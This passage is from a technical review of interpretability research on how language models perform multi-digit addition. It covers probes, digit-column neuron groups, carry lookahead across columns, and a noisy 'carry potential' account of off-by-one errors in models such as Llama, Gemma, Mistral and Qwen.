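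The probes' tasks differed in difficulty, which may partly explain why the carries, sum, digits and output seem to appear in that order. The sum probes only had to distinguish ten neighbouring answers, such as 500 to 509, and had 400 examples of each. The digit probes had 1,000 examples in total, spread over all three-digit answers. The carry out of the hundreds is also easy to detect from a rough estimate of the sum, because it depends only on whether the sum reaches 1,000.

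### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that each deal with one column. They ran models on 1,000 three-digit sums without carries and gave every neuron a Fisher score for each column. The score is high if a neuron responds similarly to all sums with the same digits in that column, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and differently to sums with other digits there. Neurons that scored above a threshold for a column formed that column's group, and the three groups overlapped little.

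To test whether the groups affect the answer, the researchers swapped activations between sums. For example, they had the model compute 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If that group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, they made these swaps at the last position, from layer 15 or 16 through layer 24, after information about the operands had reached that position. The table shows how often a swap changed the intended digit and left the other two alone.

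| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models have three-digit tokens, so neither their input nor their output separates the digit columns. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best for each group, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

The swaps also had side effects. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points, but the intended answer gained only 31. The answer with both the tens and the units swapped gained 11, and about 30 points went to numbers that no combination of the two answers' digits could produce. In OLMo 2 7B, the same swap made an answer with only the hundreds digit changed 11 points more likely. The groups are also very large, together containing on average about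 60% of the MLP neurons in a Llama layer. The experiment is good evidence that the columns have partly separate pathways, but it doesn't show how the neurons add.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller set of 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP of Llama 3.1 8B that help add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons cluster by the period of the wave they write, such as 2, 5 or 10, rather than by digit. The two groupings overlap, because waves with those three periods depend only on a number's last digit.

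One patching result from Feucht and colleagues is also consistent with the model handling the hundreds separately. When they moved the internal result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 but sometimes answered 114. They suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds place when it counts months.

The columns don't stay fully separate, however. In Yan's 2026 study, the direction for a given units-column sum depended on the digits in the tens column. Across different tens digits, the average cosine similarity of these directions (1 means identical) fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. As with the directions for the tens digit, a rotation could convert one set into another almost exactly, so the change was regular. This dependence may occur because the model has to turn three digits into a score for one token,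 such as 578.

The search gave a different result for Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token. After the operands arrived at layer 28, most MLP neurons belonged to the hundreds group, which supplies the first digit of the answer. A tens group was large for only four layers, and there was no units group. *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that the brief tens group may determine whether a carry reaches the hundreds. That would be consistent with one-column lookahead, but sums without carries can't test it.

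### How a carry gets from one column to the next

If separate neurons handle the units and the tens, a carry from the units must still affect the tens somehow. *Modular Arithmetic* also tested this most directly, by swapping activations in Llama 3 8B in ways that should introduce a carry. In one example, the model computed 347 + 231 = 578 with the units group's activations replaced by those from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The probability of 572 rose the most, while that of 582, the answer if the units group passed on its carry, rose much less. Swaps in the tens group likewise produced the new tens digit but mostly no carry into the hundreds.

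The researchers conclude that separate mechanisms probably determine the carry. The groups of neurons may also not be linked at all. The swap changes what the units neurons write but leaves the original operands in the vector at the last position, so other neurons can still use the units digits, 7 and 1, to compute that no carry is due. If the model estimates each column's incoming carry directly from the operands, it can compute the columns in parallel, and a correct units digit doesn't guarantee a correct carry into the tens.

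*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) traced a carry step in small models trained only on addition. In a two-layer model, the first layer mostly added the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then determined which columns should receive a carry, and the final MLP added it. For three language models with about 7 billion parameters, Kruthoff reports only "suggestive evidence" of the same arrangement.

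No one seems to have located the equivalent step in a large pretrained model. Dalton reported in November 2026 that no earlier study had found an internal representation that changes a digit, updates the resulting carry and leaves the rest of the answer intact. Yan's edits, such as changing 423 to 453, replace a digit in a finished sum, so they don't meet this standard.

Dalton also tried to control carries in two training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using pairs of problems in which flipping one carry should change a single digit. Shifting the model's activation vector along a probe's carry direction had no more effect than shifting it in random directions. A method that learns which part of a vector to swap produced the expected answer for 12.5% of 64 pairs in the finished model and 1.6% in the earlier stage, while ordinary patching never produced it.

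These failures are weak evidence about direct answering, because the model was writing out its steps and may have recovered the original carry from its own text. The carry signal was also faint. At the end of the prompt, a probe on the finished model read the incoming carry correctly 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

### Column sums and carries in longer numbers

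Wen and colleagues also trained probes on each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers as the model wrote each digit of the sum of three ten-digit numbers. Up to layer 23, the probes for the column sum's last digit and for the answer digit did little better than guessing, and the vectors clustered mainly by the digit the model had just written.

At layer 24, both digits suddenly became readable, as did the carry potential, a decimal number built from the column sums further right, whose whole part is the carry. For the hundreds in 147 + 255, the tens contribute 0.9 and the units 0.12, which gives 1.02 and a carry of 1. A probe for the carry itself performed more unevenly across the middle layers but peaked at about the same layer.

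When Wen and colleagues probed the outputs of attention and the MLPs separately, information about the carry rose most sharply in the attention outputs, and the MLPs mostly followed. Attention can draw on several positions at once, so it could collect digits from many columns in a single step. They didn't identify the heads responsible, and they say they have not located a full circuit. The column sum and the carry potential appear at the same time, which suggests that the model doesn't add a column first and then wait for its carry. But the model may have computed one of them earlier, in a form that the probes could not read.

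The answer digit did not show up in the logit lens until about layer 30. For some layers before that, a probe could decode the digit from the vector, but the model's final scoring step could not. Llama showed a similar delay. Its sum was readable by layer 19, but the answer did not rank first until layer 23 or later.

### When errors enter the calculation

An error could already be present when the carry first appears at layer 24, or it could arise while later layers turn the result into a token. Wen and colleagues' results are better evidence of which quantity is wrong than of when it goes wrong. At the digit they studied most closely, 93% of the errors were off by one, as a wrong carry would produce. They also trained a probe to read the column sum at the last layer, on data in which half of the model's digits were wrong, and it was right 89% of the time. Even if all the probe's mistakes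 were on wrong digits, it would still have found the correct column sum for about 79% of those digits.

In another test, they calculated each answer digit from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential. This got 86.7% of digits right, about the same as the model itself. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they supplied the true carry, but only to 90.5% with the true column sum. They conclude that the carry is the main weak point. Part of the difference may come from the carry-potential probe, which had the harder task of estimating a continuous quantity. In a separate comparison, a probe that classified the carry directly was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% when the carry was obtained by rounding down the estimated carry potential.

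These tests used the last layer, where the model has already chosen a digit, so they can't show when an error arises. The probes at layer 24 can't show this either if their scores combine right and wrong answers. The model wrote the correct digit about 86% of the time, so a probe for the correct digit and a probe for the written digit would mostly agree. Scoring both probes at each layer on wrong answers alone would be more informative. If the wrong digit is already easier to read than the correct one at layer 24, the error was there from the start.

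In one related case, the error clearly came late in the computation. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as "twenty months after October" wrongly, Feucht and colleagues moved its internal result into an addition problem. In 63% of these tests, the model then gave the correct sum (30 in this example). In those tests, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. An ordinary sum doesn't need that conversion, but the model must still turn its internal result into a token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J goes wrong at this step.

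Most of the other studies can't show where errors begin because they examined only problems the model answered correctly. Mamidanna and colleagues scored their reduced network only on sums the full model solved, and Yan's patching used only pairs that the model answered correctly. The sums used to find the digit groups had no carries, and Llama 3 8B solved all of them. These results describe how models compute short sums correctly. In a longer sum, Llama also has to pass carries between three-digit tokens, and no one seems to have traced that step inside a model.

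## Anticipating carries before the lower digits are written

When a model reaches the equals sign, it can attend to every digit of both operands, so it has all the information it needs to work out a carry before it writes the lower digits.

### What exact lookahead requires

In a sum of two numbers, a column whose digits add to 10 or more produces a carry, whatever comes in from the right. A column that adds to 8 or less stops any carry, and one that adds to 9 passes on any carry it receives. The carry into a digit therefore depends on the nearest column to its right that does not add to 9.

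A network could combine these columns in parallel rather than check them one after another. Two neighbouring columns act like a single column. If the left one passes carries on, the pair behaves like the right one; otherwise, it behaves like the left one. In 147 + 255, the tens column passes carries on and the units column produces one, so the pair produces a carry into the hundreds. The same rule joins pairs into blocks of four and those into blocks of eight, and the grouping doesn't affect the result. Carry-lookahead adders in computer chips use this to work on many columns at once. Joining blocks in pairs takes three rounds for eight columns and seven for 100.

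Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so depth alone isn't an obvious obstacle. Attention could also skip the rounds by attending directly to the nearest column whose digits don't add to 9. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that addition belongs to AC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve at any input length, provided each gate can take any number of inputs. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, a small model trained only on addition had separate steps for adding digits without a carry, detecting a carry, and detecting a sum of 9.

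With more than two operands, a column whose digits sum to t turns an incoming carry c into an outgoing carry of floor((t + c)/10). If the tens digits of four numbers add to 28, the outgoing carry is 2 when the incoming carry is 0 or 1, and 3 when it is 2 or 3. These rules combine in the same way as with two operands, but fewer columns have an outgoing carry that doesn't depend on the incoming one.

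Long lookahead is rarely necessary. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add to 10 or more, 45 add to 8 or less, and 10 add to 9. For random digits, the chance that the next L columns all pass a carry on is therefore

10^(−L)

A model that checks m columns and guesses when they all add to 9 gets the carry wrong in about 10^(−m)/2 of sums, which is 5% for one column, 0.5% for two and 0.05% for three. Each further column reduces the error rate by only a tenth as much as the one before, so training on ordinary sums does little to teach the model to check more columns.

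### The one-digit lookahead heuristic

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models look exactly one column ahead for a carry. They tested Mistral 7B and the first Gemma 7B, which write numbers one digit at a time, and Llama 3 8B. They used ten datasets of 5,000 sums each, covering sums of 2 to 11 numbers between 100 and 899, and each prompt included one worked example or none.

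In Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit at a time, linear probes at the equals sign could read the answer's hundreds digit with high accuracy and the tens digit less well, but their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 0.24 at every layer. In Llama 3, which writes all three digits at once, probes could read all of them. Baeumel and colleagues concluded from these results that Mistral and Gemma do not use the units when they write the hundreds digit.

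The probe result doesn't establish this, because a model that anticipates carries needs only the carry out of the units, not the units digit. Suppose a vector holds that carry perfectly and nothing else about the units. The best guess for the units digit is then 0 if there is a carry and 9 if there is none, which is right 19% of the time. A model that represents the carry exactly could therefore give a probe accuracy slightly below 0.24. A probe for the carry itself would have been a better test.

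The heuristic itself is a formula. For k operands, it estimates the carry into column i from the column sum t_(i−1) to its right, and considers the smallest and largest carry that could reach that column:

c_i = floor(t_(i−1) / 10) or floor((t_(i−1) + c_max) / 10), with c_max = floor(9k / 10)

The carry is certain when the two values agree, and the heuristic picks one at random when they differ. In 147 + 293, the tens add to 13, and both values are 1. In 147 + 255, the tens add to 9, and the values are 0 and 1, so the heuristic writes the wrong first digit half the time. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add to 28 and c_max is 3, so the heuristic picks between 2 and 3.

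The researchers tested the formula for two operands on five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different carry pattern. The table shows how often the models wrote the correct hundreds digit. The figures for Gemma 2 9B, a later model, come from a revised manuscript by Baeumel and colleagues.

| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
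| Units carry, tens stop it | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Units carry, tens pass it on | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% | 94% |
| Tens produce a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% | 80% |

Errors are concentrated in the two sets where the tens add to 9, as the heuristic predicts. Llama 3 8B, however, got at least 99% right in all five sets, so it can evidently follow a carry across two columns within a single token.

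### A strict limit doesn't fit the numbers

A model that ignores the units digits can't distinguish 246 + 155 from 256 + 142, because the tens digits add to 9 in both. Whether it carries always, never or sometimes, any accuracy it gains on sums like the first is lost on sums like the second, so its accuracies on the two sets should add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 167% for Gemma 7B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B. With 100 sums per set, chance could shift these totals by several points, but not by 48 or more, so all three models must have used some information from the units.

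Baeumel and colleagues noticed that Gemma 2 9B did better than expected on cascading carries, and suggest that it tends to carry in uncertain cases. That would explain its 94% accuracy on those sums, but the same tendency should have produced a very low score on the sums without a carry, where the model got 80%.

The overall accuracy figures also need correcting. Two digits can add to anything from 0 to 18, and the heuristic is unsure about only one of these 19 values. From this, Baeumel and colleagues calculated an expected accuracy for the first digit:

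(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

This treats all 19 column sums as equally likely. They aren't, because only one pair of digits adds to 0 while ten pairs add to 9. With uniform digits, the heuristic is unsure about a tenth of sums and wrong about half of those, so the expected accuracy is 95%. More generally, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be any digit, and with k operands the heuristic is unsure about k − 1 of the ten possibilities. For 2 to 10 operands, its expected accuracy is

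1 − (k − 1)/20

The preprint reports that the models' first-digit accuracy matches 97.4% almost exactly. Gemma 7B wrote the first digit correctly in 97.1% of two-operand sums without a worked example and 98.0% with one. Both figures are well above 95%, and the sampling error for 5,000 sums is about 0.3 points. Mistral scored 94.6% without an example and 97.5% with one.

A model that looks only one column ahead could score slightly above 95% by always assuming that no carry arrives when the tens add to 9. The units produce a carry in only 45% of cases, so this strategy would be right 95.5% of the time. The answers in this test never exceeded 999, which excludes some sums with carries and raises the figure to about 96% if all remaining pairs were equally likely, but Gemma still scored higher.

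In the version published in November 2025, Baeumel and colleagues make a stronger claim than in the preprint's abstract. They describe the heuristic as an upper bound on performance that limits all the models they investigated, regardless of size. But in the revised manuscript, which still uses the 97.4% calculation, Gemma 2 9B gets 98.8% of first digits right without an example and 99.2% with one, so it beats even the uncorrected bound. Its results on the five carry sets predict nearly the same score. If it is right 87% of the time when the tens digits add to 9, which happens in a tenth of sums, and almost always otherwise, its overall accuracy should be about 98.7%.

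### More operands

With more than two operands, the random choice in the heuristic matters a lot. The table compares the published prediction, the recalculated one, and a third strategy that also uses only the next column but assumes the most likely carry into it. The last two columns show how often the models wrote the first digit correctly without a worked example.

| Operands | Published prediction | Recalculated | Likeliest carry | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
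|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 95.5% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.6% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 95.1% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 95.1% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 94.5% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

The three predictions are for a hundreds digit when all lower digits are random. They fit this test only approximately, because the first digit of a longer sum is often in the thousands place and the operands' hundreds digits ranged only from 1 to 8.

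The third strategy does well because, in a four-operand sum, carries of 1 and 2 are much more common than carries of 0 and 3. The heuristic can't determine the carry into the hundreds when the tens sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. If it ends in 9, any carry from the units raises the hundreds carry by one, and this happens 93% of the time. If it ends in 7, only a carry of 3 is enough, which happens 2% of the time. Only an 8 is hard to guess, because it needs a carry of at least 2, which happens 40% of the time.

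One-column lookahead therefore doesn't by itself explain why accuracy falls as operands are added. A model with that limit could still get about 95% of first digits right with six operands. The predicted decline comes mostly from assuming that the model guesses blindly, and Baeumel and colleagues give no separate evidence for that assumption. Accuracy in Mistral and Gemma falls roughly along the predicted curve up to five operands, but inaccurate column sums or poorly estimated carries could produce a similar decline.

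The models do far worse than any of these predictions when sums have many operands. For ten operands, the recalculated prediction is 55%, but Mistral scored 16.1% and Gemma 10.5%. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge the shortfall and suspect that such long sums are rare in training.

### How far the lookahead reaches

Wang and colleagues tested longer carry chains in Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, which all use single-digit tokens. They define a chain's length as the number of columns that produce the carry or pass it on. In 35556 + 24447, the units produce a carry and the next three columns, which each add to 9, pass it on, so the length is four. They paired such sums with similar ones such as 35556 + 24442, where the same three columns add to 9 but receive no carry.

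| Model | Length 1 | Length 4 | Length 6 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, carry | 99.2% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B, no carry | 98.3% | 80.2% | 67.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 7B, carry | 99.3% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemma 7B, no carry | 99.2% | 37.3% | 31.7% | 26.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, carry | 91.2% | 48.2% | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, no carry | 98.1% | 44.2% | 12.4% | 0.2% |

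For chains of length four, the accuracies with and without a carry add up to 110% for Mistral, 118% for Gemma and 92% for Llama 2. These totals are close to the 100% expected from models that can't tell the two kinds of sum apart. Mistral mostly failed to carry, while Gemma mostly carried when it shouldn't have. In the three-digit sums with chains of length two, the totals were far above 100%. The effect of lower columns therefore seems to fade gradually, from reliable for the next column to partial for the one after it and almost none for columns further away.

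Inside the network, carry prediction also relies mainly on the next column. Wang and colleagues changed one operand so that a carry arose, then copied the attention information from the changed digit into the original sum. In Mistral, doing this for a single attention head raised the probability of the carried digit by up to 52 percentage points for a carry chain of length one, but by only about 2 points for length two. The most important heads attended to the two digits in the next column, and their attention moved one column to the right with each new answer digit. For longer chains, they showed no such regular pattern.

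When the researchers switched off the top two heads, Gemma's accuracy on chains of length one fell from 99.3% to 1.5%, and most of its answers matched the sum without the carry. These heads are therefore necessary for ordinary carries. The weak effect at length two is less conclusive, because the test changed one head at a time and several heads might share the information about more distant columns.

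Baeumel and colleagues found a similar pathway in Gemma 2 9B. They used the neuron groups from *Modular Arithmetic*, which had suggested that a short-lived tens group might signal a carry into the hundreds. As the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the tens group's activations with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. Over 200 swaps of this kind, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8. The tens group evidently helps to determine the carry, although similar swaps mostly failed to transfer a carry in Llama 3. Because all of these carries came from the tens themselves, the test doesn't show whether the group also responds to the units. Testing that would require swapping in a sum where the tens add to 9 and the units produce the carry.

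Wang and colleagues also tried to correct Mistral by adjusting its attention as it generated each answer. When a carry was due, they made the model attend more to the column that produced it, and when none was due, they blocked attention to the next column. Accuracy on 20-digit sums rose from 2% to 38%, but at 60 digits it remained close to zero. The improvement locates part of the fault in the model's attention, but the method isn't a practical repair because their program worked out the carries from the operands in advance.

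### Training a model to look further

The same type of network can learn to look for carries across more columns. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on a mixture in which 30% of the sums contained carry chains, 30% were similar-looking sums without a carry, and the rest were random. After training on chains of up to ten columns, the model correctly answered 99.7% of sums with four-column chains and 91.7% of those with ten-column chains.

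The model kept its original mechanism for short chains and developed a second one for longer chains. One attention head began comparing the operands' digits before the equals sign appeared. Another then attended directly to the column where the carry started, skipping the columns that only passed it on. This closely resembles the direct search described above. When the researchers switched off the second head, accuracy fell to 51.6% on chains of four columns and 54.2% on chains of ten, about as good as guessing whether to carry. Accuracy on chains of one and two columns stayed at 100%.

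Accuracy dropped sharply for chains longer than those in training, so the model had not learned a rule that works at every length. But the experiment shows that the architecture can learn to look more than one column ahead. Random sums would have included few of these chains, since only one position in 10,000 is followed by four columns that all add to 9.

### Larger and newer models

Baeumel and colleagues tested Llama 3 across a token boundary with six-digit sums, where the thousands digit is the last one in the first token. They compared 100 sums without carries, 100 in which the hundreds produced a carry, and 100 in which the tens produced a carry that the hundreds passed on, such as 111,382 + 111,634. The 8B model's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in the last group.

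Llama 3 70B shows a similar pattern in the revised manuscript. It got the thousands digit right in 79% of the sums without carries, 67% of those with a carry from the hundreds and 48% of those with a cascade. Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence that the heuristic doesn't depend on model size. However, the model made many mistakes even without carries, and it lost 12 percentage points on carries that one-column lookahead should handle. The test also had no sums in which the hundreds digits added to 9 without a carry, so the results can't show whether the model distinguished such sums from cascades.

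There are examples from closed models, but no equivalent experiment. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT with GPT-4 was very likely to answer 633,331 + 266,667 with 900,000 or another number beginning with 9. The correct answer is 899,998, because four columns add to 9 but the units add to 8, so nothing carries. Bie and colleagues counted close carry errors, but their counts don't separate sums that need long lookahead from sums that don't. No one seems to have published results for sets of matched cascades on the strongest models of 2026.

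The number of carries in a sum is a poor measure of how far ahead a model must look to write the first digit. The sum 888 + 888 has three carries, but each can be determined from a single column. In 147 + 252 there are no carries, but a model must check every column to be sure of the first digit. This may be one reason why Singh and Strouse found no relation between accuracy and the number of carries in GPT-3.5. Jelassi and colleagues linked failures in small models to two carries in a row, and longer runs made no further difference. These carries need not be a cascade either, because each column may produce its own. The errors were concentrated in the two highest digits, although these models did not have to write the digits in any order.

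### Writing the units first

If a model writes the units first, it never has to look ahead, and each new digit requires only the previous column and the digit already written there. The carry that came into column i−1 is

c_(i−1) = (s_(i−1) − t_(i−1)) mod 10

and the carry that leaves it is

c_i = (t_(i−1) + c_(i−1) − s_(i−1)) / 10

For 147 + 255, the model writes the units digit, 2, and then the tens digit, 0. At the hundreds, it can infer that the tens column received a carry and passed one on, because the tens digits add to 9 but the written digit is 0. The written digit therefore resolves the case in which one-column lookahead fails, a digit sum of 9. The method works for up to ten operands, because the incoming carry is then never more than 9.

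Several of the small models that handled numbers of unfamiliar lengths wrote their answers from right to left, but their position labels or restricted attention also helped, so the order alone can't explain their success. Baeumel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang-Li and others in which making a language model work in that order improved its arithmetic.

Simply asking for reversed digits seems less effective, as Dalton's test on Olmo suggested. The model still has to find the right digits and write them in an order it has rarely seen.

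### Extra positions before each digit

A model that writes the leading digit first may do better if it has more positions in which to prepare the carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, October 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in small transformers with 4.8 million parameters, trained from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer directly. With a space token between all neighbouring digits, three models got 89%, 80% and 78% of the answers exactly right. A single model trained without spaces got 1% right.

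Multiplication makes lookahead harder, because a column adds up several products and its incoming carry can be as large as 30. The researchers trained the model on a mixture in which problems with many carries were common. The middle digits depend on the most products and the largest carries, and the model learned them last with spaces and never learned them without spaces.

The model predicts each digit at the space before it. In the thousands column, the vectors at this space formed a ring, ordered by the size of the incoming carry. To test whether the model used these vectors, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the vector in one problem with the vector from another that had a different carry but, in nearly all cases, the same column sum. When they did this after the fifth of the model's six layers, the model produced the digit implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. Replacing the vector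 after earlier layers worked less often.

For the next column to the left, the carry first affected the answer at a different space, the one before the previous digit. That digit also depends on this carry, so the model had prepared the carry there before reaching the column it belonged to. This is direct evidence of lookahead in a model that writes the leading digit first. However, because the column sums were matched, changing the carry also changes the column's total, so the swaps can't separate the two.

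It is still unclear why the spaces help. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces let the model predict a digit at a position that doesn't also have to represent another digit. The spaces also provide extra positions for computation and may make the digits easier to line up. Putting spaces only in the operands or only in the answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

The earlier tests on GPT-3.5 and Olmo suggest that extra separators don't give the same benefit to models that haven't trained with them. In the multiplication models, the remaining errors were concentrated in the middle digits and almost always off by one. Such errors would result from a carry that is one too high or too low, or from a small shift in the angle that represents the digit.

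## The carry as a noisy continuous signal

In the tests of longer carry chains, columns further right had less influence on the digit a model wrote, but the influence extended beyond one column. Wen and colleagues propose an account in which the influence fades in this way. They suggest that a model estimates the carry as a decimal number and rounds it down to a whole number, so a small error in the estimate can change the carry when the true value is close to a whole number.

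### Carry potential

The decimal number is the carry potential. For column i, it adds up the column sums to the right, each with a tenth of the weight of the one before:

Φ_i = t_(i−1)/10 + t_(i−2)/100 + … + t_0/10^i

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add to 5, and the carry brings this to 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

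Adding the parts of the operands to the right of the column gives the same number, since 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds. The whole part therefore always equals the carry, and the fractional part is the rest of the correct answer, here 51. If the potential is just below a whole number, the answer continues with digits such as 98 or 99. If it is just above a whole number, the answer continues with digits such as 00 or 01.

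### From noise to an error rate

Suppose the model's estimate of the potential is Φ + ε, where the error ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model then uses the carry floor(Φ + ε). Let d be the fractional part of Φ. The carry comes out too small if ε is below −d, and too large if ε is at least 1 − d. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, these two cases have probabilities Q(d/σ) and Q((1 − d)/σ), so

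P(error) = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

The table shows the result for σ = 0.05.

| Carry potential | Distance to the nearest whole number | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 0.49 | practically 0 |
| 1.90 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 1.96 | 0.04 | 21% |
| 2.00 | 0 | 50% |

The graph of the error rate is low and flat between whole numbers and rises steeply at each one, a shape Wen and colleagues compare to a bathtub.

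The formula gives odd results when the potential is a whole number. At a potential of 0, it predicts a 50% chance that the carry is too small, although a carry can't be less than 0. At a potential of 1.00, as in 147 + 253, it predicts a 50% error rate however small the noise is. A model could avoid this by rounding up from 0.995, because the potential at the hundreds moves in steps of 0.01 in three-digit sums. These cases matter less in long random numbers, where the potential is rarely a whole number.

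### Testing the formula on Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues tested this account on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They placed the sum and the equals sign at the start of the model's reply, so that the next token had to begin the answer. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so every digit they analysed followed only correct digits.

They then grouped the digits by their true carry potential and measured how often the model was off by one in each group, leaving out groups with few examples. Errors were most common near potentials of 1 and 2 and rarest near the midpoints. The formula fitted best with σ at about 0.05, with an R² of 0.80.

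An error in a sum of three twelve-digit numbers shows how this differs from the one-digit lookahead heuristic. When adding 651507672825, 369229089834 and 294552136401, the model correctly wrote 131528 and then wrote 9 instead of 8. The potential at that digit is 0.899, so no carry was due, and the formula gives a chance of about 2% for this mistake. The lookahead heuristic rules it out entirely, because the digits in the next column add to only 7, and even the largest possible carry into that column, 2, would not bring it to 10.

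The same pattern appeared in two other models. σ was about 0.05 for Qwen3-8B when adding three twelve-digit numbers, and about 0.07 for Gemma 3 4B when adding three ten-digit numbers. The fits were somewhat weaker, with an R² of about 0.7. A small transformer trained only on addition also showed the pattern partway through its training.

The fitted curves predict where errors occur better than how many there are. With random digits, every fractional part is about equally likely, so the formula's average error rate is about 0.8σ. For Qwen3-4B, this predicts errors in 4% of digits, but the model got about 14% wrong. The predicted and actual rates are 4% and 7% for Qwen3-8B, and 6% and 27% for Gemma. Other kinds of error can't explain this gap in Qwen3-4B, because the great majority of its errors were off by one. The highest and lowest columns, whose error curves have a different shape, may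 explain some of it.

### More operands

The noise grows quickly with more operands. For ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, the fitted σ rose from 0.05 with three operands to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At σ = 0.25, the formula predicts errors in about 5% of cases even when the potential lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers, where errors are least likely.

Wen and colleagues suggest that attention has to collect information from more digits, which dilutes the signal, but they haven't tested this. If each operand contributed independent noise, σ would grow with the square root of the number of operands and reach only about 0.065 with five. The measured σ grows much faster, so adding operands must also make the estimate worse in some other way.

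One-column lookahead also predicts that accuracy falls as the number of operands grows. With σ = 0.25, the noisy-carry account predicts an average error rate of 20%, the same rate that lookahead predicts for five operands when column sums have realistic frequencies. So total accuracy can't always distinguish the two accounts.

### Noise or one-column lookahead?

The bathtub shape can't fully separate the noisy signal from the one-digit heuristic either. With three operands, the heuristic leaves the carry undetermined only when the next column sum ends in 8 or 9. In these cases the potential is always within about 0.2 of a whole number. A model that guessed then would also make its mistakes near whole numbers, although its error peaks would be wider and flatter.

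Two-operand sums whose tens digits add to 9 offer a clearer test. The heuristic of Baeumel and colleagues predicts a wrong hundreds digit half the time, whatever the units digits are. If the model has a noisy estimate of the potential, errors should become rarer as the sum of the units digits moves away from 10. The table compares the two predictions, using σ = 0.05.

| Sum | Units digits add to | Carry potential | One-digit heuristic | Noisy estimate |
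|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 | 0 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 142 + 254 | 6 | 0.96 | 50% | 21% |
| 147 + 255 | 12 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 259 | 18 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |

The noise value used here comes from sums of three ten-digit numbers. The noise is probably smaller when adding two short numbers, in which case errors would fall off more steeply on both sides of 1.

No one seems to have published error rates sorted by the units sum, but the available overall rates fit a noisy estimate better than a coin toss. With random digits and the borrowed σ, the formula predicts that a model will get the hundreds digit wrong in 32% of these sums when the units produce a carry and in 24% when they don't. Baeumel and colleagues measured 23% with a carry and 29% without for Mistral 7B, and 19% and 14% for Gemma 7B. All four rates are well below the 50% expected from a coin toss, but Mistral did worse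 without a carry, which the formula doesn't predict.

The formula also suggests why models can follow a carry across two columns much better than across four. Each further column contributes a tenth as much to the potential. When a chain is four columns long, the potential is within about 0.001 of 1 whether or not the carry arrives, and noise of 0.05 hides the difference almost completely. This agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models could barely distinguish such sums. But Mistral and Gemma were also strongly biased, in opposite directions, so explaining their errors would require a shifted rounding threshold for each model as well as noise.

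For larger models, only the written answers are available, but they are enough to test the noisy-estimate explanation. In two-operand sums, the close carry errors that Bie and colleagues counted occur where the next column totals 9 or 10, so the potential is within 0.1 of 1. With σ = 0.05, about 98% of the predicted errors would fall in this range. In their data, an extra carry next to a total of 9 and a missed carry next to a total of 10 were much more common than any other combination. Researchers could also sort these cases by their exact distance from 1. If the model makes a noisy estimate, the error rate should fall steadily with distance, whereas under the one-digit heuristic it should jump depending on whether the next column's digits add to exactly 9.

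### Lines of equal column sum

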